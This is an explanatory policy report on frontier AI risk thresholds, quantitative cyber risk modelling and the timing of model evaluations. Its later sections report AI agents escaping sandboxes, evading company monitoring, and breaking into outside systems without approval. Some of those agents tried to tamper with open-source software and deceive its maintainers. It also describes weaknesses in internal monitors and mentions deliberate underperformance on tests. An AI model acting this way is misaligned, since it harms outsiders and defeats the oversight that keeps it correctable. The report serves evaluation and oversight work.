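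In the United States, the NSA director decides which models are "covered frontier models" based on their cyber ability. These case-by-case judgements do not set a public threshold that other testers could apply.

Britain has no threshold, but CAISI and the Japanese, South Korean, Singaporean, Canadian and Australian institutes may have their own. The Network's first best practice document, which the AI Security Institute announced in July 2026, does not set a shared one. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator who follows it will get a score but won't know from it whether the score is too high.

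### What companies have published

METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies, all except those of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA. The most common ones concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Nine policies also state conditions for halting a release, and eight state conditions for halting development.

The count does not reflect large differences in the baselines companies use. For its "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares its models with a baseline without generative AI, while Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios. A new model that gives the same dangerous help as a rival's model already on sale could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not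 Meta's, because it would not be the only source of that help.

Koessler and colleagues had warned that if baselines include competitors' models, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Stelling and colleagues found related clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without them.

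A company's written thresholds can also be hard to apply. METR counts xAI among the nine and notes that it emphasizes quantitative benchmarks. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft policy had specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capability.

Stelling and colleagues graded the same twelve policies against 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The highest score for defining risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company is willing to accept, was Meta's 22%, followed by OpenAI's 16% and xAI's 13%.

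Companies scored low even though they say what harms they fear. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI gives a figure of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. These definitions cover only severity. A risk threshold also needs a probability, and no company in the study states what probability of such an event it would accept.

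Capability thresholds rarely include numbers either. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantitative thresholds, and many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help is meaningful. OpenAI defined its threshold for AI self-improvement more clearly, so an outsider could at least argue about whether a model had crossed it. A model would cross that threshold if it allowed an advance as large as the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustained this pace for several months.

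The grades are a limited measure of safety. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which contributed to the policy of G42, one of the companies they graded. They assessed whether a policy contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. They also describe their criteria as aspirational. A company could keep its Seoul promise on thresholds by setting only capability thresholds and still score close to zero on risk tolerance. But the central finding depends little on how strict the grading is, because readers can check whether a policy states an acceptable probability of harm.

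Both studies used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.1. Anthropic's first place in the grades is therefore based on a policy it has since replaced.

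## Why it is hard to put a number on acceptable risk

Companies and institutes may have avoided publishing an acceptable probability of disaster partly because others could hold them to it. A government that wanted to choose one would also face several problems, and more research would solve only some of them.

Risk managers usually estimate a risk first and then decide separately whether it is acceptable, a sequence described in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). In risk analysis, an organisation estimates how likely a harm is and how serious it would be. In risk evaluation, it compares the result with criteria it chose earlier. The analysis is mainly technical, and it is hard for frontier AI because the worst harms are rare, test scores don't predict damage well, and nobody knows how much protection safeguards give. Choosing the criteria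 is political, since no experiment can show how many deaths a country should accept in exchange for the benefits of AI.

The baseline for judging a new model's risk is partly technical and partly political. Researchers can measure what attackers can already do without the model, but someone has to decide whether that excuses the model's developer.

### Harms with no record of frequency

Insurers can price the risk of car accidents because they have records of so many, but there is no such record for AI disasters. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) write in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that there is little data on harms directly linked to AI systems, which makes it hard to check any estimate against reality.

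By the statistical rule of three, testers who see no failures in n trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that the system fails with the same probability p on each one, so the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 trials without a harmful answer, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. If people sent the released model a million similar requests a day, that rate would mean 1,000 harmful answers a day.

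Even this modest guarantee holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use, and attackers violate both conditions. They search for a request that works instead of sending a random sample, and they can then reuse it and share it, so one success leads to many more. A new jailbreak might work almost every time on a model that refused all 3,000 of the testers' requests. The trials can also differ from real use because the model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently.

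Murray and colleagues mention biological weapons as a partial exception to the lack of data, because the absence of attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on how common they are. But that limit may not hold now that would-be attackers have capable models to help them, which they lacked for most of that time.

Rare harms can also account for most of the total damage. If one catastrophe would do more damage than decades of ordinary incidents, an average from ordinary years will be much too low. Murray and colleagues concede that their method probably underestimates the total in such cases, and they recommend modelling extreme events separately.

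### From a test score to damage

A capability test measures one cause of harm, and turning its score into an estimate of damage takes several more guesses. For example, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2025) used past cases, a risk model and a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters to estimate the damage from worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. It concluded that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite exploits, data-destroying worms would plausibly cause billions of dollars in extra damage a year.

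The survey's respondents also estimated the chance that at least one worm attack would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026. When they assumed the ability was widely available, their median estimate roughly tripled, and their median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

These figures are unusually concrete, but they all assume that a model has had a particular effect. A high benchmark score does not show that a model has raised a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to elite level. An institute would have to run a large uplift study with people of the right skill to find that out, and repeat it for later models.

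Capabilities also interact. A model that finds software flaws may add little danger until it can also work unsupervised for hours. Murray and colleagues point out that the risk from one capability may look tolerable on its own but become intolerable when combined with another capability. A company that checks each capability against a separate threshold could miss this combined risk, even if every test was accurate.

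### Safeguards of unknown strength

The earlier example of a £1 billion cyberattack assumed that safeguards kept half of the criminal groups from using a model, but nobody knows the real fraction. AISI has timed how long experts take to get past a safeguard. These times are useful for comparing models, but they don't show what share of attackers a safeguard would stop. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to get past might stop nearly every amateur working alone, but almost nobody after someone publishes the method.

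*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) argues that current company policies have a basic weakness because they do not measure the risk itself. Without that measurement, a company cannot know how much its safeguards reduce the risk or show that they are sufficient.

### A baseline that keeps moving

The American draft guide counts only the risk that a model adds to existing tools. Every estimate made this way depends on what those tools can do, and tools for cyberattacks improve quickly. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. It had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, the closed models can handle tasks roughly two to three times as long as the open ones can.

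Suppose a company finds in January that its new closed model has crossed a threshold for cyber ability, and decides not to release it. If open models keep trailing closed ones by the same lag, by August anyone will be able to download a model that is about as capable and remove its refusals. The company could then argue that releasing its own model would add almost no risk, and compared with the tools already available, that might be true. The same model would fall back below the threshold, even though the world had become more dangerous.

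A fixed baseline avoids that result, but it becomes outdated. If the baseline is as old as OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biological and chemical weapons, every new model will eventually exceed the threshold, which will then no longer separate unusually dangerous releases from ordinary ones.

Once an ability is freely available, a threshold for closed models can no longer keep it from attackers. The threshold can still delay attackers' access before then, and four to seven months is long enough to repair a lot of software if the developer warns the people who maintain it. When a closed model crosses the threshold, governments could also start preparing for the day the ability becomes freely available. The threshold keeps its original purpose for a developer about to publish the most capable open weights, because that release would itself raise the baseline of freely available abilities.

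### Six steps from a benchmark to a sum of money

The most detailed published attempt at numbers comes from SaferAI, the organisation whose staff graded the company policies. Its method, published in two papers in late 2025, turns a model's benchmark scores into an estimate of the damage from cyberattacks in a year. It has six steps:

1. **Choose the scenarios.** Each one combines a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. Existing classifications gave 560 possible combinations, and the researchers worked with four cybersecurity experts to settle on nine.
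2. **Break each scenario into quantities.** These are the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. The researchers divide the attack itself into stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' aims and techniques.
3. **Estimate the risk without AI.** The researchers use incident records, threat intelligence and past cases, and an expert reviews each scenario.
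4. **Pick a measure of AI ability.** From more than 20 benchmarks they chose Cybench, which has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.
5. **Estimate what AI changes.** Experts consider an imaginary model that can solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty, and estimate each quantity again for attackers who have that model.
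6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and calculates the result, which gives a spread of possible yearly damage instead of a single figure.

The arithmetic is simple. Expected damage is the number of attackers, times the attempts per attacker, times the chance that each attempt succeeds, times the damage per success. If an attack succeeds only when every stage does, its chance of success is the product of the chances for each stage, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ. If it can succeed by any of several independent routes, its chance of success is one minus the chance that they all fail.

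Almost all the difficulty is in estimating the inputs. In one published scenario, a criminal group breaks into a small business, copies its files and encrypts them for ransom. One step requires the attackers to run their own code on the victim's machines. The researchers noted that about half of companies had modern detection tools, though this might not hold for small companies. They also thought that a small security team might not act on an alert in time, and that attackers who failed with one technique could try another. From this they put the chance of success at this step without AI at 50%, with a range of 20% to 90%, and wrote beside the estimate, "Warning: source material is weak."

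They also tested whether their reviewer would notice mistakes. They replaced three of the scenario's twelve probabilities with false ones, rewrote the reasons to match, and sent the altered scenario to a cybersecurity expert, who knew some values might be false. The table gives each best guess with its range.

| Stage of the attack | Original estimate | False estimate | Expert's response |
|---|---|---|---|
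| Running code on the victim's machines | 50% (20–90%) | 85% (60–95%) | A little high; perhaps 60% (40–80%) |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% (25–90%) | 90% (50–98%) | A little high |
| Collecting the files | 90% (75–95%) | 25% (10–40%) | Unlikely to hold attackers back much |

Murray and colleagues concluded that the review process works, at least for cyber risks. The expert pushed back in the right direction on all three altered numbers, but he was only one person, he had been forewarned, and two of his objections were mild. The experiment is some evidence that a reviewer will catch a large error, but no evidence that 50% is a better estimate than the expert's own 60%.

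Multiplying the three original best guesses gives 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 32%, before counting the other stages. The researchers look beyond the best guesses because the ranges are so wide. The product would be about 4% if all three values were at the bottom of their ranges, and 77% if all three were at the top. Drawing values at random many times shows how unlikely both extremes are.

Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one of the nine scenarios. For each quantity, they gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess and their confidence in the range. They then discussed their disagreements and estimated again. A single scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, so the researchers used AI models acting as cybersecurity specialists to make estimates on a larger scale, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

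### What the cyber models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time raised the estimated risk above the level without AI. The estimates were substantially higher still for a hypothetical system that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently benefited more from AI. Depending on the scenario, AI increased the number of attackers, how often each one attacked, the chance that an attack succeeded, or the damage it caused.

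Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, and their results support that advice. The experts disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable models, which are the ones a threshold is meant to catch. The experts also disagreed far more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about probabilities, which cannot go above 100%.

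The simulated experts estimated a lower total risk than the human experts and were more confident in their estimates, and the gap widened with harder tasks. Nobody can yet tell which group was closer to the truth. Results that depend on simulated experts could be too low for powerful models while appearing more precise than the human estimates.

The method has other limits that matter for thresholds. It treats most of the quantities as independent, although a more reliable attack would presumably attract more attackers. It favours familiar kinds of attack, a choice its designers defend for forecasts of about a year. It also assumes that test results are accurate. If testers failed to draw out a model's full ability, or the model deliberately underperformed, the risk estimates for every scenario would be too low. The researchers expect this uncertainty to outweigh all the others.

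Finally, the nine scenarios do not add up to the total damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks. A regulator with a yearly limit on that damage would first have to work out what share of the total each scenario represents, then divide the limit among them. The researchers describe this as a use for the method, but they acknowledge giving up breadth to make the scenarios detailed enough to estimate.

### The Berkeley proposal

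Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, also want thresholds based on probabilities. In a January 2026 paper, they argue that companies' thresholds for cyber risk usually lack a specific threat model and that governments' thresholds are vague. They propose using a Bayesian network, as SaferAI does for its final step, but put more emphasis on revising the estimate whenever new evidence arrives.

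A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each point stands for something uncertain and each arrow shows that one affects another, with probabilities attached. In a small example with invented numbers, analysts think there is a 30% chance that a new model can write much more convincing phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. A phishing campaign has a 15% chance of success if the model has this ability and a 10% chance if it doesn't, so their overall estimate of the chance of success is 11.5%. They then run a test that comes out positive for 80% of models with the ability and 20% of models without it, and the new model tests positive. Bayes' rule raises the 30% to about 63%, which raises the estimated chance of a successful campaign to about 13.2%. If their threshold was 13%, the model has crossed it.

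Benchmark scores, red-team results and other evaluations would provide the inputs for the AI part of the network, and evidence about attackers and defences would provide the rest. The paper's case study on phishing covers more realistic messages, better targeting, automated infrastructure and a larger volume of attacks, as well as AI tools for defenders. The paper offers a way to break the problem into measurable variables and recombine them. Jackson and colleagues deliberately do not propose a definitive threshold, and they acknowledge that Bayesian networks have important limitations.

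The example shows one of those limitations. The analysts needed to know how often the test is right, how much better messages help a campaign, and where to put the threshold. The network combines the first two correctly if someone supplies them, but it doesn't help set the threshold. Its advantage is that a critic who thinks 80% is too generous can change that figure and see whether the conclusion still holds.

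### The comparison with nuclear power and aviation

AISI and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, held a workshop at the AI Action Summit in February 2025 for AI specialists and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. The OECD had recently run an expert survey and a public consultation on AI thresholds. Google DeepMind, Meta, SaferAI and the EU AI Office also took part in the workshop, according to the organisers' account, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*.

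Aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, an example the account discusses under the heading "Beware the analogy". By the rule of three, showing this from experience alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of flying for a single aircraft. Engineers instead estimate how often individual parts fail and work out which combinations would bring down the plane. They can do this because they have long records for the parts and know what an aircraft is for.

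Some workshop participants said that frontier AI lacks both advantages. The technology is new and keeps changing, there is little data on past incidents, and people use the systems for almost anything. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators first discussed thresholds.

That reply has some historical support. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an essay by the team behind the six-step method, recounts that the American case for reactor safety once relied on physical barriers that were supposed to contain even the worst accident. In 1966 experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could break through them. Regulators then had to argue that such an accident was unlikely enough, which required probabilities.

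WASH-1400, the first systematic study of nuclear reactor risk, drew heavy criticism when it appeared in 1975, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the danger than the spectacular failures regulators had concentrated on, and the Three Mile Island accident that same year began with such events. The commission later set a benchmark of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

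The nuclear industry learned from risk estimates that were poor at first. A reactor stays in service for decades, so its operators can compare the estimates with what happens. It is less clear that AI companies could learn in the same way, because a frontier model may be out of date within months. Murray and colleagues say the central obstacle to checking their own predictions is the speed at which AI abilities and the pattern of attacks both change, which makes it hard to attribute a change in one to the other.

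A second difference is that the nuclear and aviation limits deal mostly with accidents, while AI risks also include attacks by people who adapt to defences. A commenter on the SaferAI essay argued that attacks would multiply if they became very profitable, and that victims would spend more on defence as their losses grew. The authors agreed that their models leave out these effects, and said this static quality was probably the models' biggest drawback. They also accepted that the nuclear comparison does not hold for loss of control, for which they are developing a more qualitative approach.

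### False precision and vague words

Many people distrust risk figures for AI because a number looks more certain than the guesses behind it. Workshop participants warned that a numerical limit can hide the value judgements that went into it. The essay's critic argued that if specialists agree on each small question but disagree about the total risk, they must disagree about how to combine the answers. The organisers choose that method themselves, so the published figure may hide what the experts actually dispute. He would rather ask experts directly how much damage they expect from a particular model, and have them explain their answers.

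The SaferAI team replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who answer a broad one may be imagining different scenarios. They cited older research in which detailed questions produced better estimates than broad ones, but admitted that these findings might not apply to their kind of model. They would like to compare the two approaches, but have so far lacked the time and the money to pay the experts.

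Their stronger reply is that numerical forecasts can be checked. A forecast that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is compatible with almost any outcome. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly damage does not change, something in the model is wrong and people can look for it. For example, one of SaferAI's ransomware scenarios predicts that once AI systems can solve nearly all of BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out so many more attacks that security firms should see the change in their data.

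Vague wording also makes a threshold easier to reinterpret after a model has reached it. Jackson and colleagues reproduce a threshold from the AI company Magic. A model reaches this threshold if a talented computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing power would have "a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure". The policy has figures for the time and budget but not for the chance, so two honest assessors could agree on every fact about the model and still reach opposite conclusions.

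On balance, the case for publishing numbers is stronger than the case for relying on words, as long as the numbers come with their ranges and the reasoning behind them. The critic's warning still applies to how people use them. With inputs as weak as those in the ransomware scenario, an estimate just below a threshold is not much more reassuring than one just above it. A developer that treated an estimate just below the threshold as permission to release would be trusting it far more than the people who produced it do. Asking experts to estimate the risk directly as well would be an easy check, because a large gap between the two figures would show that the risk model had left something out.

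### How much risk to accept

Suppose the technical problems were solved, and everyone agreed that releasing a certain model would create a one in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. On average, that is ten deaths a year. A government might accept ten deaths a year from a useful technology and still refuse to run any risk of losing 10,000 people at once. Statistics cannot settle whether it would be right to treat the two differently.

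Choosing a unit also requires judgement. SaferAI measures cyber risk in dollars, which suits ransomware payments better than the harm done when a hospital has to turn patients away. The people who profit from a model, or use it at work, are often not the ones an attacker would harm. Participants at the summit workshop wanted governments, developers, academics, civil society and the public all to have an ongoing role in setting thresholds. They also warned against groupthink, because companies tend to set thresholds for the same few dangers, and against using one standard for areas with very different evidence. For example, cybercrime is well documented, while risks from autonomous AI are much newer.

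Acceptable risk also depends on the benefits people get in return. In its report of 18 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee drew on OECD estimates to say that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output and make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. But Britain has no agreed figure for the harm it would tolerate to get these benefits, which is the first of the committee's ten gaps.

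The committee would leave the choice to the government, informed by research institutions. This seems right because AISI can estimate how likely a harm is, but its technical staff have no special authority to decide how much of it the public should bear. The committee also noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when a company's safety assessment differs from a public one. An agreed threshold would at least give the two sides a common standard for discussing their disagreement.

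Parliament could not impose such a standard on most of the industry, because most frontier models come from American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction. The committee has asked for evidence on how the UK could help to secure a global convention on AI safety and security during its G20 presidency in 2027.

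## When to test: from training to use after release

Even if Britain agreed on a threshold, someone would still have to decide when to check models against it. A model's abilities change while its developer trains it, and they can change again after release, when people connect it to new tools. A single test just before release can miss both changes.

In October 2024 the AI Security Institute was testing models before release, because it thought release sharply increased exposure to their risks. It also tested released models, and it described a "more sophisticated approach" with three triggers for a test:

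- A model beats the previous best on general benchmarks, whether during training or in use.
- The developer makes a significant change to a released system. It might add web search, let the model take in longer texts, or let customers fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data.
- Someone else makes an advance that affects the model, such as better software for running agents or a new way around safeguards.

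This was a plan for the future, and it did not define how large a change had to be to count as significant. It also did not include testing when a company's own staff start using a new model, although serious incidents have since occurred at that stage.

| Stage | What a test can reveal | Who normally has access |
|---|---|---|
| During training | A sudden gain in ability, or misbehaviour that the training encourages | The developer |
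| Before internal deployment | Whether the model can get around the company's own monitoring and access limits | The developer and a few invited outsiders |
| Before public release | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, while the developer can still respond | The developer, and institutes and private evaluators by agreement |
| After release | The effects of new tools, fine-tuning and jailbreaks | Any user, or anyone who downloads the model if its weights are public |

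### During training

Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training and can test each one. If a copy shows a sudden gain in hacking ability, the developer can still pause training, tighten security or prepare safeguards. A low score at this stage is weaker evidence than one later, because the developer may not have finished teaching the model to follow instructions or use tools.

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the think tank GovAI, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) wrote that third-party evaluators have mostly tested models before deployment, through external interfaces.

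OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough in a stated setting. OpenAI treats this as a distant goal because each new level of capability brings complexity that aircraft and reactors do not have. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents. Such documents would restrain a company much more if outsiders could read them and object.

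Two weeks later, on 12 October, the AI Security Institute (AISI) took a similar view of the timing in a post on technical best practice. It wrote that recent progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems, especially as risks now emerge "during AI development itself", and called for new technical practices and controls. The Prime Minister had committed the UK on 22 September to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, described the post as technical guidance on gaps in the training and evaluation of models.

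This is a change from 2024, when AISI identified release as the point where exposure rises sharply. But AISI is not seeking to mandate requirements, so its new view does not by itself give it access to models during training. Companies have more reason to refuse outsiders access during training than at release, because a partly trained model and the records around it could reveal how they do their research.

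### Before internal deployment

Frontier companies use new models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, as Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues wrote in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Staff use such models to write code, run experiments, and train or monitor other models. The public cannot misuse a model at this stage, but the model may be working close to the company's most sensitive systems.

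In July 2026, during internal tests, OpenAI models exploited a flaw in their sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted software. They evaded the company's monitoring and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had reached the internet through misconfigured test environments and accessed the systems of three organisations. According to The Next Web's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026), Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April, but the company did not begin its review until 23 July, at least twelve weeks later.

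A test just before public release would have come too late to prevent these break-ins. At this earlier stage, the tester needs to examine the company as well as the model, because a capable model is less dangerous if monitors cover everything it does and someone acts on their warnings. The UK AI Security Institute has done some of this work, and in July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking frontier companies' internal monitors.

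These monitors are often AI agents that review another agent's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them. In December, AISI reported that several properties that make this monitoring possible were weakening in the models it had tested before deployment. A company that keeps the same monitor could therefore catch less with each new model.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice already require developers to plan for the risks of using models internally. Under SB 53, developers send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. A six-week period of internal use could therefore start and end between two quarterly summaries. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed insufficient controls on internal deployment, training and containment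 among the ten gaps it identified.

### Before public release

The institutes have the most experience with testing models before deployment. AISI had begun these tests by February 2024, three months after its founding. If a test finds a problem at this stage, the developer can still strengthen a safeguard or delay the launch.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes one such test, in which AISI received an early snapshot of an Anthropic model on 22 September 2025 and looked for signs of misalignment, such as attempts at self-preservation. AISI varied key features of the test environment to check whether they explained the model's behaviour. Outside testers gave Anthropic summaries of their first findings. The company tried to reproduce these findings and compared them with its own results on the snapshots and the final versions, which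 is important because customers do not get the snapshot.

Anthropic says it gives outside evaluators access over the internet with settings that prevent the company from storing the content of their tests. This helps keep an institute's questions secret. But testers learn little from this access about how the company monitors the model or which employees can use it.

Testers usually have little time. In September 2026 the White House asked companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. That is longer than AISI needs for its lightest tier of testing. If a company kept to its planned release date, AISI would have 17 fewer days to test.

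Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should put more effort into work that does not depend on early access, such as research and support for British testing firms. This would make AISI less vulnerable to another hold, but it would not solve the timing problem, because private firms also need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

The American government has its own procedure for this stage. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had finalised a voluntary framework. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks* mentions media reports that the administration did not plan to publish it. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell how long the tests last or whether they cover internal use.

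### After release

A released model can become more dangerous even if nobody changes its weights. A developer may connect it to new tools, or someone may publish a jailbreak. Cheaper computation may also increase the danger, because attackers can afford to let the model work on a problem for longer. AISI found that larger computing budgets raise scores on many tests.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. In October 2026 AISI studied open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. It found the filtering effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". The models were specialised biology tools rather than frontier models, but the same problem could affect any model that people can download. A test on release day could correctly find that a model lacked an ability, and a user could still restore it by fine-tuning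 the model a month later.

Anyone can test a public model, so institutes need less cooperation from companies after release. Outsiders may also find problems first. In 2025 AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre explored whether vulnerability disclosure, the established way of reporting software flaws to the people who can fix them, could work for AI safeguards.

A developer's options after a bad test result depend on how it released the model. If the model runs on its own servers, the developer can withdraw a feature or block a new jailbreak, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 at the last point when a finding about an open-weight model can still affect its release. Developers update closed models too often for any institute to repeat its intensive tests each time, so quick automated tests are probably the only practical way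 to decide which updates need a closer look.

### AISI's testing incident

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine cyber test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, agents under test had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI had run a single cyber challenge 122 times with several models, and agents had acted on the live internet without approval in ten of the runs. The team contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it.

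CyberScoop reported that two models took a combined 19 malicious actions, and that the models tested included Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the actions were attempts to tamper with open-source software and deceive its maintainers.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' filters against hacking. The agents had not escaped from a sandbox, and the test conditions were unlike those in a public product. AISI accepted that its choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour, but it had not anticipated the extent or severity.

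AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed its test design. It also worked on how it makes risk decisions during tests, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. On 1 October, AISI announced that it could resume most of its testing, but it called the changes a first phase and said more work remained.

The pause also had a downside. About two months passed between the incident report and the resumption. At the doubling rate AISI had estimated earlier in the year, the length of cyber tasks models can complete grows by about a third in that time.

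### The risk of testing itself

Testers measure the most a model can do by giving it a goal and powerful tools, then switching off the safeguards. Those same conditions let the model do the most damage. It can harm outsiders who never agreed to take part, and they may not know it. A researcher at the security firm SentinelOne told The Next Web, "There are victims of these models we might not know about."

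AISI had been working on containment before July. In March it published a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of sandboxes. In April it reported that an open-source agent inside one of its sandboxes had identified AISI by name, inferred who a human operator was and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. Early in July it described using frontier models to look for security mistakes in its research platform. But a stronger sandbox would not have prevented the July incident, because the agents had permission to use the internet.

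A small trial could easily have missed the problem. Agents misbehaved in about 8% of the runs. If each run had that chance independently, a trial of ten runs would have had about a 43% chance of showing nothing wrong. The real runs were probably not fully independent, since CyberScoop reported that agents sometimes left public messages for one another. That makes the danger harder to predict from a small trial and strengthens the case for monitoring every run live.

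Testers disagree about whether agents should have any internet access during tests. Security researchers have long isolated dangerous software while they study it. Dan Lahav, the chief executive of Irregular, a private firm that tests models for developers, argues that testers can measure a model's ability only if their tests are as close as possible to the real threat. He has an interest in the answer, because Irregular's mistakes let models reach the internet during tests. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* called for an urgent discussion of standards for internet access in tests before release.

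Lahav is right that an attacker would have the internet, but that doesn't mean every test needs it. The Network advises switching off access unless a test requires it. Under that rule, someone at AISI would have had to justify live access for this particular challenge, not just for cyber testing in general.

OpenAI responded by reviewing how outsiders test its models, including their requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a test. This is reasonable, since OpenAI supplies the models and can switch off their filters. But it gives a developer more say over how an independent evaluator tests its products. If OpenAI refused access to the tools a real attacker would use, an institute would learn less about the danger from a low score.

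It is less clear who should hear about an accident in testing. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office without undue delay. By 25 August, no European authority had publicly said it had been told of any of the summer's incidents, and it was not settled whether they met the legal definition of a serious incident. The duty also does not cover institutes that only test providers' models. AISI published its own account within a week of finding the problem.

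The incident is a reason to run dangerous tests more carefully, but a weak reason to stop them. The behaviour appeared in models from two leading companies, and AISI could later recreate it to study why Mythos 5 had attacked. Without such tests, users with no security team watching might be the first to see this behaviour.

### Embedded assessments

Outside testers who use a model only over the internet cannot see most of what matters before release, such as which systems an internal agent can access or whether anyone reads the monitor's warnings. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside the company, usually in its offices, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. Inspectors already work this way in nuclear power, banking and food production.

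METR carried out the first one in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor internal agents. The evaluator found several previously unknown weaknesses. In one case, changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so monitors were much less likely to check it. METR thought this would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

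In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could ask staff how the data had been put together and request a fuller set of transcripts, but they could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) described a further pilot by Apollo Research with OpenAI.

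The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed their companies to hosting such assessments. Charnock and colleagues want the assessments to begin with the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether models behave as intended throughout their life cycle. They recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every three months. Evaluators who stay on site could see a model before staff start using it widely, without waiting for a release date.

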